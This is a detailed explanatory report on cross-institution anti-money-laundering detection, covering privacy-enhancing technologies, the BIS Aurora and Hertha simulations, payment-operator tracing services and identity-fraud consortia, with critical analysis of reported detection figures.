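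Noise of this size has little effect on statistics about large groups. The average of 10,000 such figures would usually be within about 0.6 of the true average. But a bank looking for launderers needs to know about individual accounts, which the noise hides. Raising ε to 10 cuts the average error to 2, which makes individual figures useful again, but it also raises the factor to about 22,000, so the formal guarantee becomes very weak. A recipient with outside information about a customer may also be able to work out which figures are theirs.

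### Training a shared model

Federated learning lets banks train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A central server sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains it on its own records and sends back the adjusted version. The server averages these versions and sends out the result for another round.

Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.5 to one warning sign, money that leaves an account within a day of arriving. Bank A, with 30,000 accounts, has seen many mules and returns a weight of 0.8. Bank B, with 10,000 accounts, returns 0.4. The average, weighted by number of accounts, is 0.7. Bank B now has a model shaped by Bank A's experience without having received any of Bank A's records.

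The adjustments can still expose customers. *FedGraph-VASP* cites research in which attackers reconstructed training data from gradients, the numbers a bank uses to adjust each weight. BIS lists the same danger and suggests reducing it with secure multi-party computation.

### Splitting secrets and comparing lists

Secure multi-party computation lets several firms calculate a joint result from figures they keep private. Suppose Banks A, B and C hold $5,000, $7,000 and $3,000 for the same customer and want to know only the total. They count in thousands and keep only the last two digits of any sum. Bank A splits its 5 into three random shares, 61, 88 and 56, which add up to 205 and so count as 5. It keeps the first share and sends one to each of the other banks. Bank B splits its 7 into 20, 45 and 42, and Bank C splits its 3 into 90, 11 and 2.

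Each bank adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result. Bank A announces 71, Bank B 44 and Bank C 0. These add up to 115, and dropping the hundred leaves a total of 15, or $15,000. No one can learn anything about a balance from a single share of it.

The result can still reveal private data. If Banks A and B share their balances with each other, they can subtract both from the total to find Bank C's. Secure aggregation, a similar method, protects federated learning by ensuring that the server receives only the sum of the banks' adjustments.

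Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common. Suppose two banks each keep a list of devices that fraudsters have used to open accounts. They convert each device's identifier to a number, and each bank chooses a secret power. Suppose a device's number is 5, Bank A's secret power is 3 and Bank B's is 5. Bank A calculates 5³, divides by 23 and sends Bank B the remainder, 10. Bank B calculates 10⁵, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 19. If the device is also on Bank B's list, Bank B calculates 5⁵, divides by 23 and sends Bank A the remainder, 20. Bank A then calculates 20³, divides by 23 and also gets 19. Because the results match, the banks know that the device is on both lists.

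Real systems use far larger numbers. The method is safer than the plain hashing described earlier, because a bank cannot test guesses without the other bank's help. But a dishonest bank could fill its list with guesses and see which ones match. The basic method also needs identical entries, because two spellings of one customer's name produce unrelated codes.

### Aurora's simulated launderers

The BIS team simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. The team mapped relationships, such as who worked for whom and who sent money to relatives abroad, then used the map to generate payments day by day. They compared the simulated payments with a third party's real payment data and with official statistics. Each record gave the payer and payee, the amount and time, the payment method, and the countries and institutions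 involved.

The team planted two kinds of laundering. In complex layering schemes, money left one account, spread through a widening set of accounts and then came back together in one. The mules kept a little at each step as pay. In smurfing schemes, launderers moved small cash deposits through one or more layers of accounts.

The team compared five detection methods: a set of rules like those in ordinary bank software; logistic regression, which combines an account's features in a simple weighted formula; a standard neural network; a graph neural network; and an isolation forest, which picks out unusual accounts without needing labelled examples. The team ran each method on the records of single firms, then on a whole country's payments, and finally on the payments of all six countries.

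Within single firms, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine learning found more than twice as many. The graph neural network found about 80% when it had all six countries' payments. Logistic regression and the isolation forest improved little with the wider data, which BIS attributes mainly to the team's decision not to tune the models individually. Pooling data may therefore achieve little if the analysis software cannot use the links between accounts.

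### What happened when BIS added privacy

The team first tried to encrypt all the data homomorphically and pool the results, but the encrypted data were too large to work with, even on a distributed system with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. That is a modest amount for a large bank, so more memory might have made the simulation workable, but a real national payment system is much larger than the one BIS simulated.

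The team then used homomorphic encryption only for details that identified customers. Each bank calculated figures about every customer's payments, added noise to them, and sent them to a central server with the customer's encrypted identifier. The server compared encrypted identifiers to find records belonging to the same person or company, then ran the model. Each bank could decrypt the identifiers in the results it received and look up the customers in its own files.

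The BIS tested this design with one pool per country and with a single pool for all six. In a hybrid version, each country kept its own pool and the countries used federated learning to train a shared model. In the fully federated version, banks shared only adjustments to the model. The table compares these arrangements with the earlier tests, using rules applied within single firms as the baseline for false positives.

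| Arrangement | What banks share | Launderers found | Cut in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in single firms | Nothing | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Machine learning in single firms | Nothing | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| Graph neural network, cross-border view, no PETs | All payments | About 80% | 75% or more |
| National pools with PETs | Protected data within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
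| Cross-border pool with PETs | Protected data across all six countries | About 75% | 80% |
| Hybrid with PETs | Protected data within each country, model adjustments across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Full federation | Model adjustments only | Slightly below 70% | 40% |

Full federation produced many more false alarms than the hybrid, though its recall was almost as high. Suppose there are 100 launderers, and the rules flag 25 of them along with 475 innocent customers. That is a precision of 5%, in line with the false-alert estimates BIS cites. The cross-border pool would flag 75 launderers and 95 innocent customers, for a precision of 44%. Full federation would flag nearly 70 launderers and 285 innocent customers, for a precision of just under 20%.

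A national pool could find a scheme's accounts in its own country, but only the cross-border pool showed how accounts in different countries were connected. The cross-border pool would also be the hardest to arrange, because six countries' laws would have to allow it. BIS points out that encrypted personal data are not anonymous while someone holds a key that can decrypt them. The legal limits on pooling may therefore still apply even if every name is encrypted.

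### Where "three times more" comes from

The BIS Innovation Hub's poster *Project Aurora Phase 2* says that phase 1 "detected 3x more money laundering", while the project's web page qualifies this as "potentially up to 3 times more". Both figures appear to compare the 75% of launderers that the cross-border pool found with the 25% that rules found in single firms. These percentages don't show what share of the money the models traced.

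That comparison combines the effects of two changes, machine learning and a wider set of data. If the banks had replaced their rules with machine learning but shared no data, they would have found more than 50% of the launderers. Pooling the data as well raised the share to 75%, which is less than one and a half times as many. At least half of the gain therefore came from better models, which a bank can adopt without permission to share data.

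The multiples are also rough. BIS's own summary says the hybrid found "almost twice as many" launderers as rules in single firms, but 70% is nearly three times 25%.

Pooling did more to reduce false positives. Machine learning in single firms left about 60% of them and the cross-border pool left about 20%, so pooling removed two-thirds of those that remained. This may matter more to innocent customers than the increase in detection. Full federation cut false positives by only 40%, about the same as machine learning in single firms.

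The privacy protection seems to have reduced detection only slightly. Recall for the cross-border view was about 80% without PETs and about 75% with them. But the strength of that protection depends on how much noise the banks added, so a small loss of recall doesn't by itself show a good balance between privacy and detection.

### Why federated learning misses links between firms

Suppose Anna pays Ben, Ben pays Carla, and Carla pays David, each using a different bank. If other banks have already caught mules who behaved like Ben, federated learning can help Ben's bank recognise him. But Ben's bank still has no record of Carla's payment to David. The weights that the banks average describe what laundering tends to look like, and nobody can use them to look up who paid whom.

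In the BIS simulation, full federation helped each firm identify more launderers among its own customers, but it could miss the connections between them. In the example, four banks might each raise an alert about one customer, and nobody would know that the alerts concerned the same money.

Firms can try to fill the gap by exchanging some information about accounts that deal with more than one of them. In *FedGraph-VASP*, three simulated crypto firms share a graph neural network's states for these accounts, using 128 numbers per account. The design uses private set intersection to find the accounts and encrypts the states before sending them. Traffic rises from 131 kilobytes to 18.5 megabytes per training round, which is still manageable.

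Exchanging states did not reliably help. On Bitcoin data, as the previous section reported, it raised F1 by less than one percentage point over ordinary federated learning. On Ethereum data, where the firms had few links, the method scored 63.5%, well below the 78.5% that firms achieved by training alone. A rival method, FedSage+, which fills in missing neighbours with invented ones, scored 85.5% on the Ethereum data but only 45.3% on the Bitcoin data, worse than ordinary federated learning.

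Encrypting the states protects them from outsiders, but the other firms have to decrypt them to use them. The researchers tested whether a recipient could reconstruct an account's original features from the states and got an R² of 0.32, so the reconstruction captured about a third of the variation in those features. The paper describes the states as "non-invertible" in its list of contributions, which is too strong given this result.

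### Sharing two numbers instead of a profile

Losavio and colleagues tried sharing much less. For each account that dealt with another bank's customers, the account's own bank disclosed the total number of payments the account had received and the total number it had sent. The other bank could subtract the payments it already knew about to see how much activity it was missing. On AMLworld's HI-Small data, models with these two counts often matched or beat a model trained on all the banks' pooled payments. Sharing the graph neural network's exact states helped only with some models and some ways of dividing up the banks.

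The researchers then used artificial tasks to test whether noise could protect what the banks shared. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. In a fan-in task, accurate counts raised the score by 4.7 percentage points. With ε at 0.1, which adds noise of about 20 payments to an average count, the gain was still 4.2 points. At that setting, adding or removing one hidden payment changes the probability of any published set of counts by only about 10%.

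States fared much worse than counts, although the privacy settings for the two rest on different definitions and are not directly comparable. In one task, sharing states without protection improved the score by 14.7 points, but adding noise turned that gain into a loss even at an ε of about 195. That ε allows probabilities to differ by a factor with 85 digits, so it offers no practical protection.

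Counts cannot replace states for every kind of laundering, although banks would probably prefer to share only counts. Counts help with fan-ins, which the receiving account's bank can already see in full. In a task based on cycles, where the evidence is a particular payment at another bank, accurate counts improved the score by 0.2 points, compared with 4.7 for states. States would therefore be more useful for following money around a cycle, but they are also harder to protect. The guarantee for counts covers only one payment at a time, so it protects a customer's whole history much less well. It also does not cover the model adjustments that the banks exchange.

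### Slow accumulation and the 240 accounts

No planted scheme in Aurora lasted more than 14 days. BIS also assumed that launderers' methods stayed the same over time, so a model trained on past schemes remained useful for new ones. Real launderers would have reason to change them once banks started using the model. The data had no missing fields, and every institution recorded payments in the same format. Real banks use different formats, and a misspelt name or missing account number could stop a server from matching two encrypted records of the same customer.

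The two-week limit matters most for dispersed accumulation. The actor with $1.2 million filled 240 accounts over several months, longer than Aurora's simulation, and then left the money there. Aurora's launderers moved money through layers of accounts, so the models could detect bursts of incoming and outgoing payments. An account that receives $5,000 and keeps it has no such burst. The 80% detection rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 240 accounts a similar model would find, and BIS did not test slow accumulation separately.

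PETs could still help in a different way, by answering a narrow question about many people. Using secure multi-party computation, all 40 firms could count how many of them had accounts opened on each device, and reveal only devices that appeared at ten or more firms. If the actor had used one phone for everything, the count would reveal it. Nearly all honest customers would stay hidden, including someone who used the same phone to open accounts at three banks. The firms could also add up each person's balances and reveal only totals above $1 million, which would expose an actor who used one real name, but also some wealthy savers.

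This is an advantage over a pool that analysts can browse, because the firms decide in advance what the computation can reveal. But these techniques only control who learns what is in the records. If every account has a different phone, name and source of money, the joint computation will find no link between them.

### Aurora's second phase and Swift's trials

In phase 2, BIS wants to move from simulations to real use. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Open call* asked firms, researchers and public agencies for case studies of PETs in operation on real personal data, not projects explored only on synthetic data. It listed uses such as matching records, training models and mapping networks of accounts across several owners' data without disclosing that data. Of these, network mapping is the closest to what an investigator would need for the 240 accounts.

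The call ran until 18 August 2025, and BIS planned a workshop in Stockholm on 7 and 8 October. In November 2026, the BIS project page still listed the project as ongoing and gave no results from the call or the workshop. When a report appears, it may describe few failures, because its examples will come from organisations that volunteered them and approved the text, and many of these may be companies selling the technology. DESILO (2026), whose product analyses encrypted data, announced in August 2026 that it was seeking a bank for its first European pilot before Article 75 takes effect.

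Swift, the payment messaging cooperative that connects more than 11,500 institutions, has also run two experiments with 13 banks (Swift, 2025). In one, the banks used PETs to check intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time, which is a form of suspicion-driven sharing. In the other, they used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions. The model was "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

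*Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a planned design in which Swift sends each bank a copy of its anomaly detection model, and the bank trains it on payments it has already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. A server combines the banks' adjustments by secure aggregation. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator.

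Swift's comparison is fairer than Aurora's headline comparison in one respect, because it compares a shared model with a single bank's model rather than with old-fashioned rules. But Swift's announcement doesn't include the detection rates, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and it doesn't mention false alarms. The test also measured detection of known frauds, which banks can label because victims complain. Swift plans to recruit more participants and then repeat the tests with real transactions.

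## Payment systems and messaging networks as observers

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the money usually travels through a payment system that serves both banks. The system's operator already has records of the payments between its members, so it could search these records for suspicious patterns without the banks building a new data pool like TMNL's. In Project Hertha, published in June 2025, BIS and the Bank of England tested how much an operator could add to what banks find by themselves. Commercial services already analyse payments across banks, mainly to catch fraud.

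### The operator's view and its gaps

Suppose Anna at Bank A sends £5,000 to Ben at Bank B through Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers. Ten minutes later, Ben sends £4,900 to Carla at Bank C. The system's operator has a record of both payments, while Bank A has only the first and Bank C only the second.

The operator in Hertha had the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and codes identifying the sending and receiving accounts. Many real operators also hold names and addresses. BIS left these out because an operator would have to link them to outside sources to use them properly, and doing so could raise privacy concerns.

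Ben's bank knows things that the operator doesn't, such as his income, how he proved his identity and whether he has just withdrawn £4,000 in cash. It also has records of his card payments and any transfers he made through other payment systems, often called rails. If Ben pays someone else at Bank B, the bank can adjust its own books, so the payment doesn't go through the system that connects the banks. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, calls these intrabank payments.

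The operator of a domestic system also cannot trace money once it goes abroad. A messaging network such as Swift carries payment instructions between institutions in different countries, so it could help trace the money there. But it would have no record of a transfer that Ben made entirely through Faster Payments.

*Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Only 57% of the payments out went through Faster Payments. Another 18% were card payments, 11% were transfers between accounts and 10% were cash withdrawals. If the same proportions applied at every step, Faster Payments would carry all of the next three steps only about 19% of the time. The data come from one bank, which also funded the research, and the proportions may differ elsewhere.

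### How the Hertha team built its test

Hertha used simulated payments, as Aurora had. Its designers trained an AI model on anonymised bank data and used it to generate transaction histories for customers whose incomes and spending resembled those of the UK population. They assigned these customers to eight artificial banks, then used a second simulation to add criminals and ensure that every payment had both a payer and a payee. The resulting dataset covered 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year.

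The data included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were illicit, or roughly nine per scheme. Some types had shapes described earlier, such as fan-ins, scatter-gathers and cycles, and one had no network pattern. Each type also had warning signs, including large cash withdrawals, payments to risky countries and sudden changes in behaviour. Only a customer's bank could see some of these signs, particularly those involving cash.

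The main model, XGBoost, is a version of the boosted trees used in other laundering studies. The team trained it on seven types of scheme from the first nine months of the year and tested it on the last three months. To imitate new criminal methods, the team withheld the labels for the other three types. One of these was a stack, a shape that also appeared among the seven training types, so it was not entirely new.

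Each method flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. About 1% of all accounts were illicit, so recall and precision were roughly equal. When a method found 44% of the illicit accounts, about 44% of the accounts it flagged were illicit.

### What the banks and the operator found

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |
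| Types in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| Unseen types | 33% | 31% | 41% |

The operator did nearly as well as the banks with far less information about each customer. When the banks also used its findings, they found 12% more illicit accounts, which raised the share they detected by five percentage points. For every 10,000 illicit accounts, the banks would find about 500 more and wrongly flag about 500 fewer innocent customers. The relative gain for unseen types was 26%.

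The team tested several ways for a bank to use the operator's risk score. Relying on the score alone gave worse results than the bank's own monitoring. The best method was to add the score as a feature in the bank's model, which could then learn from past investigations when the score was reliable. Taking the higher of the bank's and the operator's scores worked less well. An operator that sent banks its scores without helping them train their models this way would probably achieve less than the 12%.

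BIS also reports average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks accounts regardless of how many it flags. These results are less clear. In the main results table, the banks score 44% alone and 50% with the operator's help, but a chart in the same publication shows 48% for the banks alone, which would make the gain much smaller. For unseen types, average precision rose only from 12% to 15%. UniTTab, a newer deep learning model, raised the combined result for those types to 24%, still below the 30% that industry advisers considered high.

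An operator can choose to flag fewer accounts and be right more often. When Hertha's operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, or 0.2% of the total, 5% of the flags were false. Those 500 would have included roughly a fifth of the illicit accounts. Catching 51% of the illicit accounts meant that 73% of the flags were false, still below the 90–95% estimated for ordinary bank alerts.

### Why past cases matter

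The operator's results depended on labelled examples. Unsupervised models, which look for unusual accounts without labels showing which ones are criminal, found 6% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for supervised models. For unseen types, unsupervised models found 5% and supervised models 31%. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would find about 1% of the illicit ones, so the unsupervised models did better than chance, but at least 92% of their flags were false.

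A model trained on known schemes was much better at finding new ones than a model that looked for anything unusual, because most unusual customers are not criminals. Someone who has just inherited money or sold a car may have a more unusual payment history than a careful money mule.

Real operators have few labelled cases of their own because banks investigate the customers. BIS suggests that operators could obtain past cases from banks or the police, or start with artificial examples. Banks would then have to keep telling the operator which flagged accounts turned out to be illicit. TMNL's banks did not share their findings with TMNL, to avoid tipping off suspects, and an operator would face the same legal problem.

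### Where the operator helped most

The gains were largest for schemes that involved many accounts at different banks and moved money mainly through the payment system. BIS singles out one gather-scatter scheme, the fan-out scheme and one of the two fan-in schemes. The operator's help doubled detection accuracy for some types of scheme.

In the fan-in example, the receiving account's bank can see every payment into the account, but it can act only on its own customer. If eight mules at eight banks pay one account, seven of the banks might see only one transfer to an outside account. The payment system's operator can see that each mule's recipient has seven other suspicious payers, and can raise the score of every mule.

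The operator was much less useful when a scheme had few accounts or mixed payment methods. If a launderer deposits cash, makes one transfer and withdraws the cash elsewhere, the operator sees only a single payment between two accounts, while the banks at each end have much better evidence.

Hertha also left out company accounts and payments between businesses, which launderers use to disguise transfers as trade. It covered one country and one retail payment system. The designers based the planted schemes on published cases and expert advice, so the test cannot show how well an operator would do against criminals who had studied the operator's methods. By November 2026 the project's page listed it as ongoing, with the Central Bank of Chile as a second central bank partner, but gave no later results.

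### Why Hertha's gain is smaller than Aurora's

Hertha's 12% improvement and the "up to 3 times more" that the BIS Innovation Hub gives for Project Aurora have different baselines. Aurora's baseline was simple rules, whereas Hertha's banks already used machine learning when they worked alone. If they had started with rules, switching to XGBoost might have produced most of a gain like Aurora's without any contribution from the operator.

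Aurora's gain over single firms that also used machine learning was less than 50%, which is much closer to Hertha's gain but still several times larger.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the data. Aurora pooled detailed payment data from 29 institutions in six countries, whereas Hertha's operator had a few fields from one system in one country. Hertha's banks could also see a fairly large part of the network because there were only eight of them. An operator might therefore add more in a country where customers use many small banks, but Hertha did not test this.

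### Tracing stolen money through Faster Payments

The Mule Insights Tactical Solution (MITS), a live UK service, traces money from a known fraud. Vocalink, a company owned by Mastercard, developed it with Pay.UK, the not-for-profit operator of Faster Payments, and launched it in late 2018. MITS can follow a payment even after someone splits it among several accounts, according to FF News' *New anti-money laundering technology sees UK fraud rings frozen*.

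Suppose a customer tells her bank that a fraudster tricked her into sending £10,000. The bank submits the payment for tracing. The software finds the payments the receiving account later made, then those made by the accounts it paid, and draws them as a branching diagram called a dispersion tree. Mastercard's *Trace and alert financial crime* (2019) explains that the service also alerts banks to suspected mule accounts among their customers and reports how many dispersion trees each has appeared in. An account that appears in the trees of ten unrelated frauds is much more suspicious than one that appears once.

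In one case, a victim's report led to a fourth-generation mule account, meaning the money had already passed through three others. Most of the account's money went to another account at the same bank, and investigators found and shut down a ring of more than 70 accounts. In another case, a blocked business account led to 29 suspects. Mastercard reported that within weeks of the launch, banks had investigated thousands of accounts and found hundreds of mules previously unknown to the authorities. It did not give exact totals or say how many of the customers investigated were innocent.

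By 2025 the service, now called TRACE, had 21 UK institutions that together handled 90% of Faster Payments, according to Electronic Payments International. It had also begun operating in the Philippines through a network of 36 banks. Its coverage is much wider than that of most of the voluntary partnerships described earlier, and a bank doesn't need to guess which other bank to ask about the next payment.

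Tracing often comes too late to recover the money. In the Lloyds data, nearly 28% of the value that arrived in mule accounts left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. A victim who notices the fraud the next morning can still help investigators find the accounts, but less than 15% of the money would remain in the first account after 24 hours.

### Scoring payments as they happen

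Mastercard's Consumer Fraud Risk service gives UK banks a risk score while a customer is making a transfer, so that a bank can stop the payment before the money moves. The service first gave the score to the sending bank. FF News (2024) reported that Mastercard had extended it so that the receiving bank gets the same score within seconds. In Mastercard's offline tests, this improved early identification of mule accounts by 60%, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mule accounts banks caught before.

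Fifteen banks use the service, covering 90% of UK account-to-account payments. Mastercard says the service played a key role in a 20% fall in 2024 in cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is deceived into making the payment.

There is good reason to doubt how much of that fall the scores caused. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to study its new rules on repaying victims. The evaluation found that the value of these scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year after the rules began in October 2024 than in 2023. Banks had also been strengthening their controls since 2023, partly because they knew the rules were coming. The rules applied to all firms at once, so the evaluation had no unaffected group for comparison and could not measure how much each cause contributed.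 Mastercard's claim covers part of the same period and has the same problem.

Pay.UK ran a more direct test with Visa and two fraud-detection companies, Featurespace and Synectics Solutions. The three companies each built a model from past Faster Payments data supplied by participating firms. *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations* gives an average "uplift" of 40%, equivalent to over £112 million of fraud a year. There were five false alerts for each correct one.

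Financial IT's *Featurespace's Pilot with Pay.UK Again Demonstrates the Potential for National Payments Systems* (2024) shows that the 40% uplift refers to fraud that the banks' existing systems had missed, not to an increase in all fraud detected. Featurespace reported detecting 43% of this missed fraud, or £138.7 million, which implies that the total missed was about £320 million. This measure is useful because it counts only what the wider view and new model added. But the partners had a commercial interest in the result, and nobody used the models to stop live payments during the test.

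Pay.UK is also developing a more limited form of sharing, described in *Enhanced Data Exchange (EDEx)*. The sending and receiving firms would exchange specified facts about a payment before it goes through. In autumn 2025 Pay.UK was still asking firms how the service should work. The service could help Anna's and Ben's banks judge her payment, but it would not by itself show what Ben does with the money next.

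### Services in the US, India and Brazil

JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and other large US banks own Early Warning Services, a data consortium whose 5,000 members include credit unions, payment companies, merchants and government agencies. *How FinCEN Is Shaking Things Up* (Pacheco, 2026) reports the company's statement that it screened $11 trillion in payments and stopped $3.7 billion in potential fraud. That is about $1 in every $3,000 screened. "Potential" fraud may include honest payments that banks blocked by mistake, and the company's total does not show what its members would have stopped without it.

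The Reserve Bank of India's innovation arm developed MuleHunter.AI, a shared machine learning tool for finding mule accounts (RBIH, 2025). The central bank announced the tool in December 2024 and has promoted it. In November 2025 the bank's governor said it was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month (Rediff, *RBI Governor*). By 10 December, 23 banks had adopted it.

The governor's figure of 20,000 accounts is hard to check. When MediaNama (2025) asked how many accounts had been identified or acted on, the central bank refused to say, arguing that it held the information in confidence and that disclosure could harm banks' competitive interests. The figure also doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to mules. Banks adopt the tool one by one, so it may work more like a shared detection model than like an operator monitoring payments between all of them.

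An operator's view could be particularly valuable in Brazil. Its instant payment system, Pix, has more than 165 million individual users and over 800 participating institutions. Mastercard's *Uniting against account-to-account fraud* (2025) says many of these institutions are small firms with limited customer checks and fraud detection tools. A mule network could spread across far more firms there than in Hertha's eight-bank simulation. However, Mastercard sells services to fill this gap, and its paper estimates fraud losses in Brazil but gives no evidence that network analysis has reduced them.

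### The 240 accounts from the operator's position

In the 240-account example, the actor funded the accounts by ordinary transfers over several months. If all the transfers went through one domestic system, its operator would have a record of every payment into the accounts and could trace the money back through earlier payments without contacting the 40 firms separately. Once investigators knew of one account, such tracing might lead them to a common source and then to the other accounts, which a name search could not do.

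Without a known account, the operator would have to pick out the scheme from everyone else's payments. Suppose it applied a model like Hertha's to the firms' million accounts and flagged 10,000. If it found 31% of the actor's accounts, as Hertha's operator did for unseen types, it would flag 74 of them. Those 74 would make up less than 1% of the alerts, and each firm would receive about two of them. This estimate is probably optimistic, because Hertha's criminals moved money in recognisable ways and the actor's accounts are mostly inactive.

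Sending 74 separate alerts could also hide the connection between them, which is the most important fact. A bank that receives an alert about a quiet $5,000 account may find nothing wrong and dismiss the alert. BIS suggests that operators could tell banks which other institutions have customers in a suspected scheme. The 40 firms could then investigate jointly instead of clearing the accounts one at a time.

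The operator would see less if the actor used several payment systems, deposited cash or moved money between the six accounts at the same firm. Fraudsters may already be exploiting such gaps. The UK consumer group Which? (2026) highlighted a sharp rise in scam payments between accounts at the same bank and to other countries.

### Who may act on an alert, and who pays

Hertha assumes that an operator only advises banks. The operator sends a risk score to every bank with an affected account, and each bank combines the score with what it knows about the customer. The bank decides whether to investigate, restrict the account or report to the FIU, then tells the operator the outcome. This division makes sense because the operator doesn't deal with the customer directly and may not know that an unusual series of payments came from a wedding or a house sale.

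It also means that an alert is useful only if the bank's staff act on it honestly. In one Indian case, police arrested eight bank employees for allegedly supplying mule accounts, according to a government answer to parliament reproduced in TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026). An employee who supplies mule accounts could dismiss an alert or warn the account holder.

UK banks have a financial reason to take fraud alerts seriously. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of APP fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Frontier Economics found that this gave receiving firms a new incentive to catch money mules. Neither the payment system's operator nor the company that supplies the scores has to pay when an alert is wrong or never arrives.

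The incentive is weaker for banks further along the chain. A second-generation mule account receives money from another mule rather than from the victim, so its bank owes no share of the reimbursement. The rules also exclude payments to crypto exchanges and, generally, payments between accounts held by the same person. Delaying legitimate payments also harms customers, though the evaluation found little evidence that the stronger controls caused serious wider harm.

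There may be no victim in the case of the 240 accounts. If so, nobody would ask for reimbursement, and a bank that ignored the operator's alert about a $5,000 balance would lose nothing under the UK rules. It would still have to report the account if it had grounds for suspicion. Hertha left some legal questions open, including whether a high score from an operator would be enough to create that duty.

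## Linking accounts opened under different names

The operator of a payment system links accounts through the payments it carries. Two accounts that have never exchanged money may still have the same phone number on file, or someone may have filled in both application forms on the same laptop. Firms can infer common control by comparing such details, without seeing a transfer.

The inference is stronger when the accounts share a detail that strangers rarely have in common. *BadLink* (2018), which describes a method for finding groups of fraudulent online accounts, gives the example of a phone number. A few relatives may well share one, but dozens of users rarely do. Timing can add to the evidence. In *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020), researchers at Alipay looked for accounts that signed up or logged in on the same devices as many others. New malicious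 accounts tended to be active in one short burst, while normal ones spread their activity evenly over the following days.

### People who don't exist

Some of the 240 accounts in the running example belong to invented people. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* defines synthetic identity fraud as combining personal details "to fabricate a person or entity in order to commit a dishonest act" for gain. Twelve fraud experts agreed on the definition in 2021. They separated primary details, such as a name, birth date and Social Security number (the US government's identifying number), from supplemental ones, such as an address, phone number or email. Supplemental details make an identity more convincing but cannot establish it. A typical synthetic identity might combine a real Social Security number with an invented name.

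A new synthetic identity has little or no credit history, so its creator applies to one lender after another until one approves. The creator may also add the identity as an authorised user on an established credit card account, whose good record then appears in the identity's credit file. According to the Federal Reserve's *How to Spot a Synthetic*, warning signs include many recent credit applications and a 30-year-old with only a few months of credit history.

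The fraud can then stay hidden for years because each lender sees a reliable customer. The creator repays on time, receives higher credit limits, and finally borrows as much as possible and disappears. In 2013, for example, the FBI announced charges against 18 people over a $200 million credit card fraud that also used sham companies. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) notes that the FBI counted "dozens" of these companies and a later Federal Reserve paper counted 80.

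A synthetic identity belongs to no real person, so nobody reports it stolen and lenders have to find these cases themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Collaboration Is Key* recommends sharing information because fraudsters often reuse the same details in several identities and use the same identity at several firms.

### How a consortium finds links

In an identity consortium, member firms send details of each new account application to a shared service, often run by a credit bureau or fraud-prevention company. These details include the applicant's name, birth date, government ID number, address, phone number, email address and device information. The service standardizes the entries, so that "12 High St" matches "12 High Street", and compares them with earlier applications.

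It then counts how often the same details appear under different identities. For example, it might find that a phone number has appeared on seven applications this month under seven names, or that one Social Security number has appeared with three birth dates. Experian's *Unlocking the Power of Fraud Consortiums* describes a commercial version that also checks shared fraud databases and watchlists. The lender receives a risk score or a link to the related cases, and decides what to do. In an example from Sardine, a company that sells such checks, an applicant's device is linked to confirmed fraud at two other firms. The lender puts the account on hold and asks for more proof of identity, because matching is never perfect.

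Suppose ten lenders each receive one credit card application. The applications have different names, birth dates, government numbers and addresses, but they all give the same phone number. Six came from one device and four from another. A lender working alone has nothing to compare its application with. A consortium that receives all ten can link them through the phone number. The devices alone would link them into two separate groups.

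Not every lender will belong to the consortium. In a survey by the research firm Celent, 73% of lenders thought fraud consortia benefited the industry, but only 34% took part in one. If three or four of the ten lenders were members, the service would still find one phone number under three or four names. That is enough for a warning, though the other lenders would not receive it.

Suppose five students share a flat and a laptop, and each applies to two banks in September. The service receives ten applications under five names, all from one device and one address. A rule that flagged any device with five or more applications would flag all five students and miss the four fraudulent applications from the second device.

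Other details help to distinguish the students from the fraudster. Each student has a different phone and gives both banks the same name, birth date and government number. The fraudulent applications come from ten supposed strangers at ten addresses who share a phone. This is why the Federal Reserve warns against relying on a single sign. But even a combination of signs can mislead. If a volunteer used her own laptop and phone number to help ten newly arrived refugees open accounts, the applications would look much like the fraudster's, and the refugees would also have new contact details and short credit histories.

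### How well the links work

Consortia publish their size more often than their accuracy. Point Predictive (2025) reported that its consortium for lenders had more than 650 members and had analysed over 270 million applications. These figures don't measure how many fraudsters the members caught because of each other's data. The research firm Datos Insights has published a case study of Early Warning's shared bank database, but Early Warning commissioned it.

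The closest independent measurement comes from *Precision Without Labels*, in which Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin looked for borrowers who had applied for several mortgages, using US data with no personal identifiers. Their preferred method had a precision of 92.3%, so about eight in every 100 links were wrong. This shows that researchers can often recognise one person's applications without a name or government number. But unlike fraudsters, mortgage applicants have no particular reason to disguise themselves.

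*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) tested sharing device details in a simulation of card fraud. The researchers divided one dataset among several simulated institutions, which shared hashed device fingerprints and the number of confirmed frauds linked to each. The fingerprints were made from features such as the device model, browser and screen resolution. Sharing helped more as the number of institutions grew, because a group's first confirmed fraud was then usually at another institution. The institutions that shared did as well as a single institution with the combined history of all of them.

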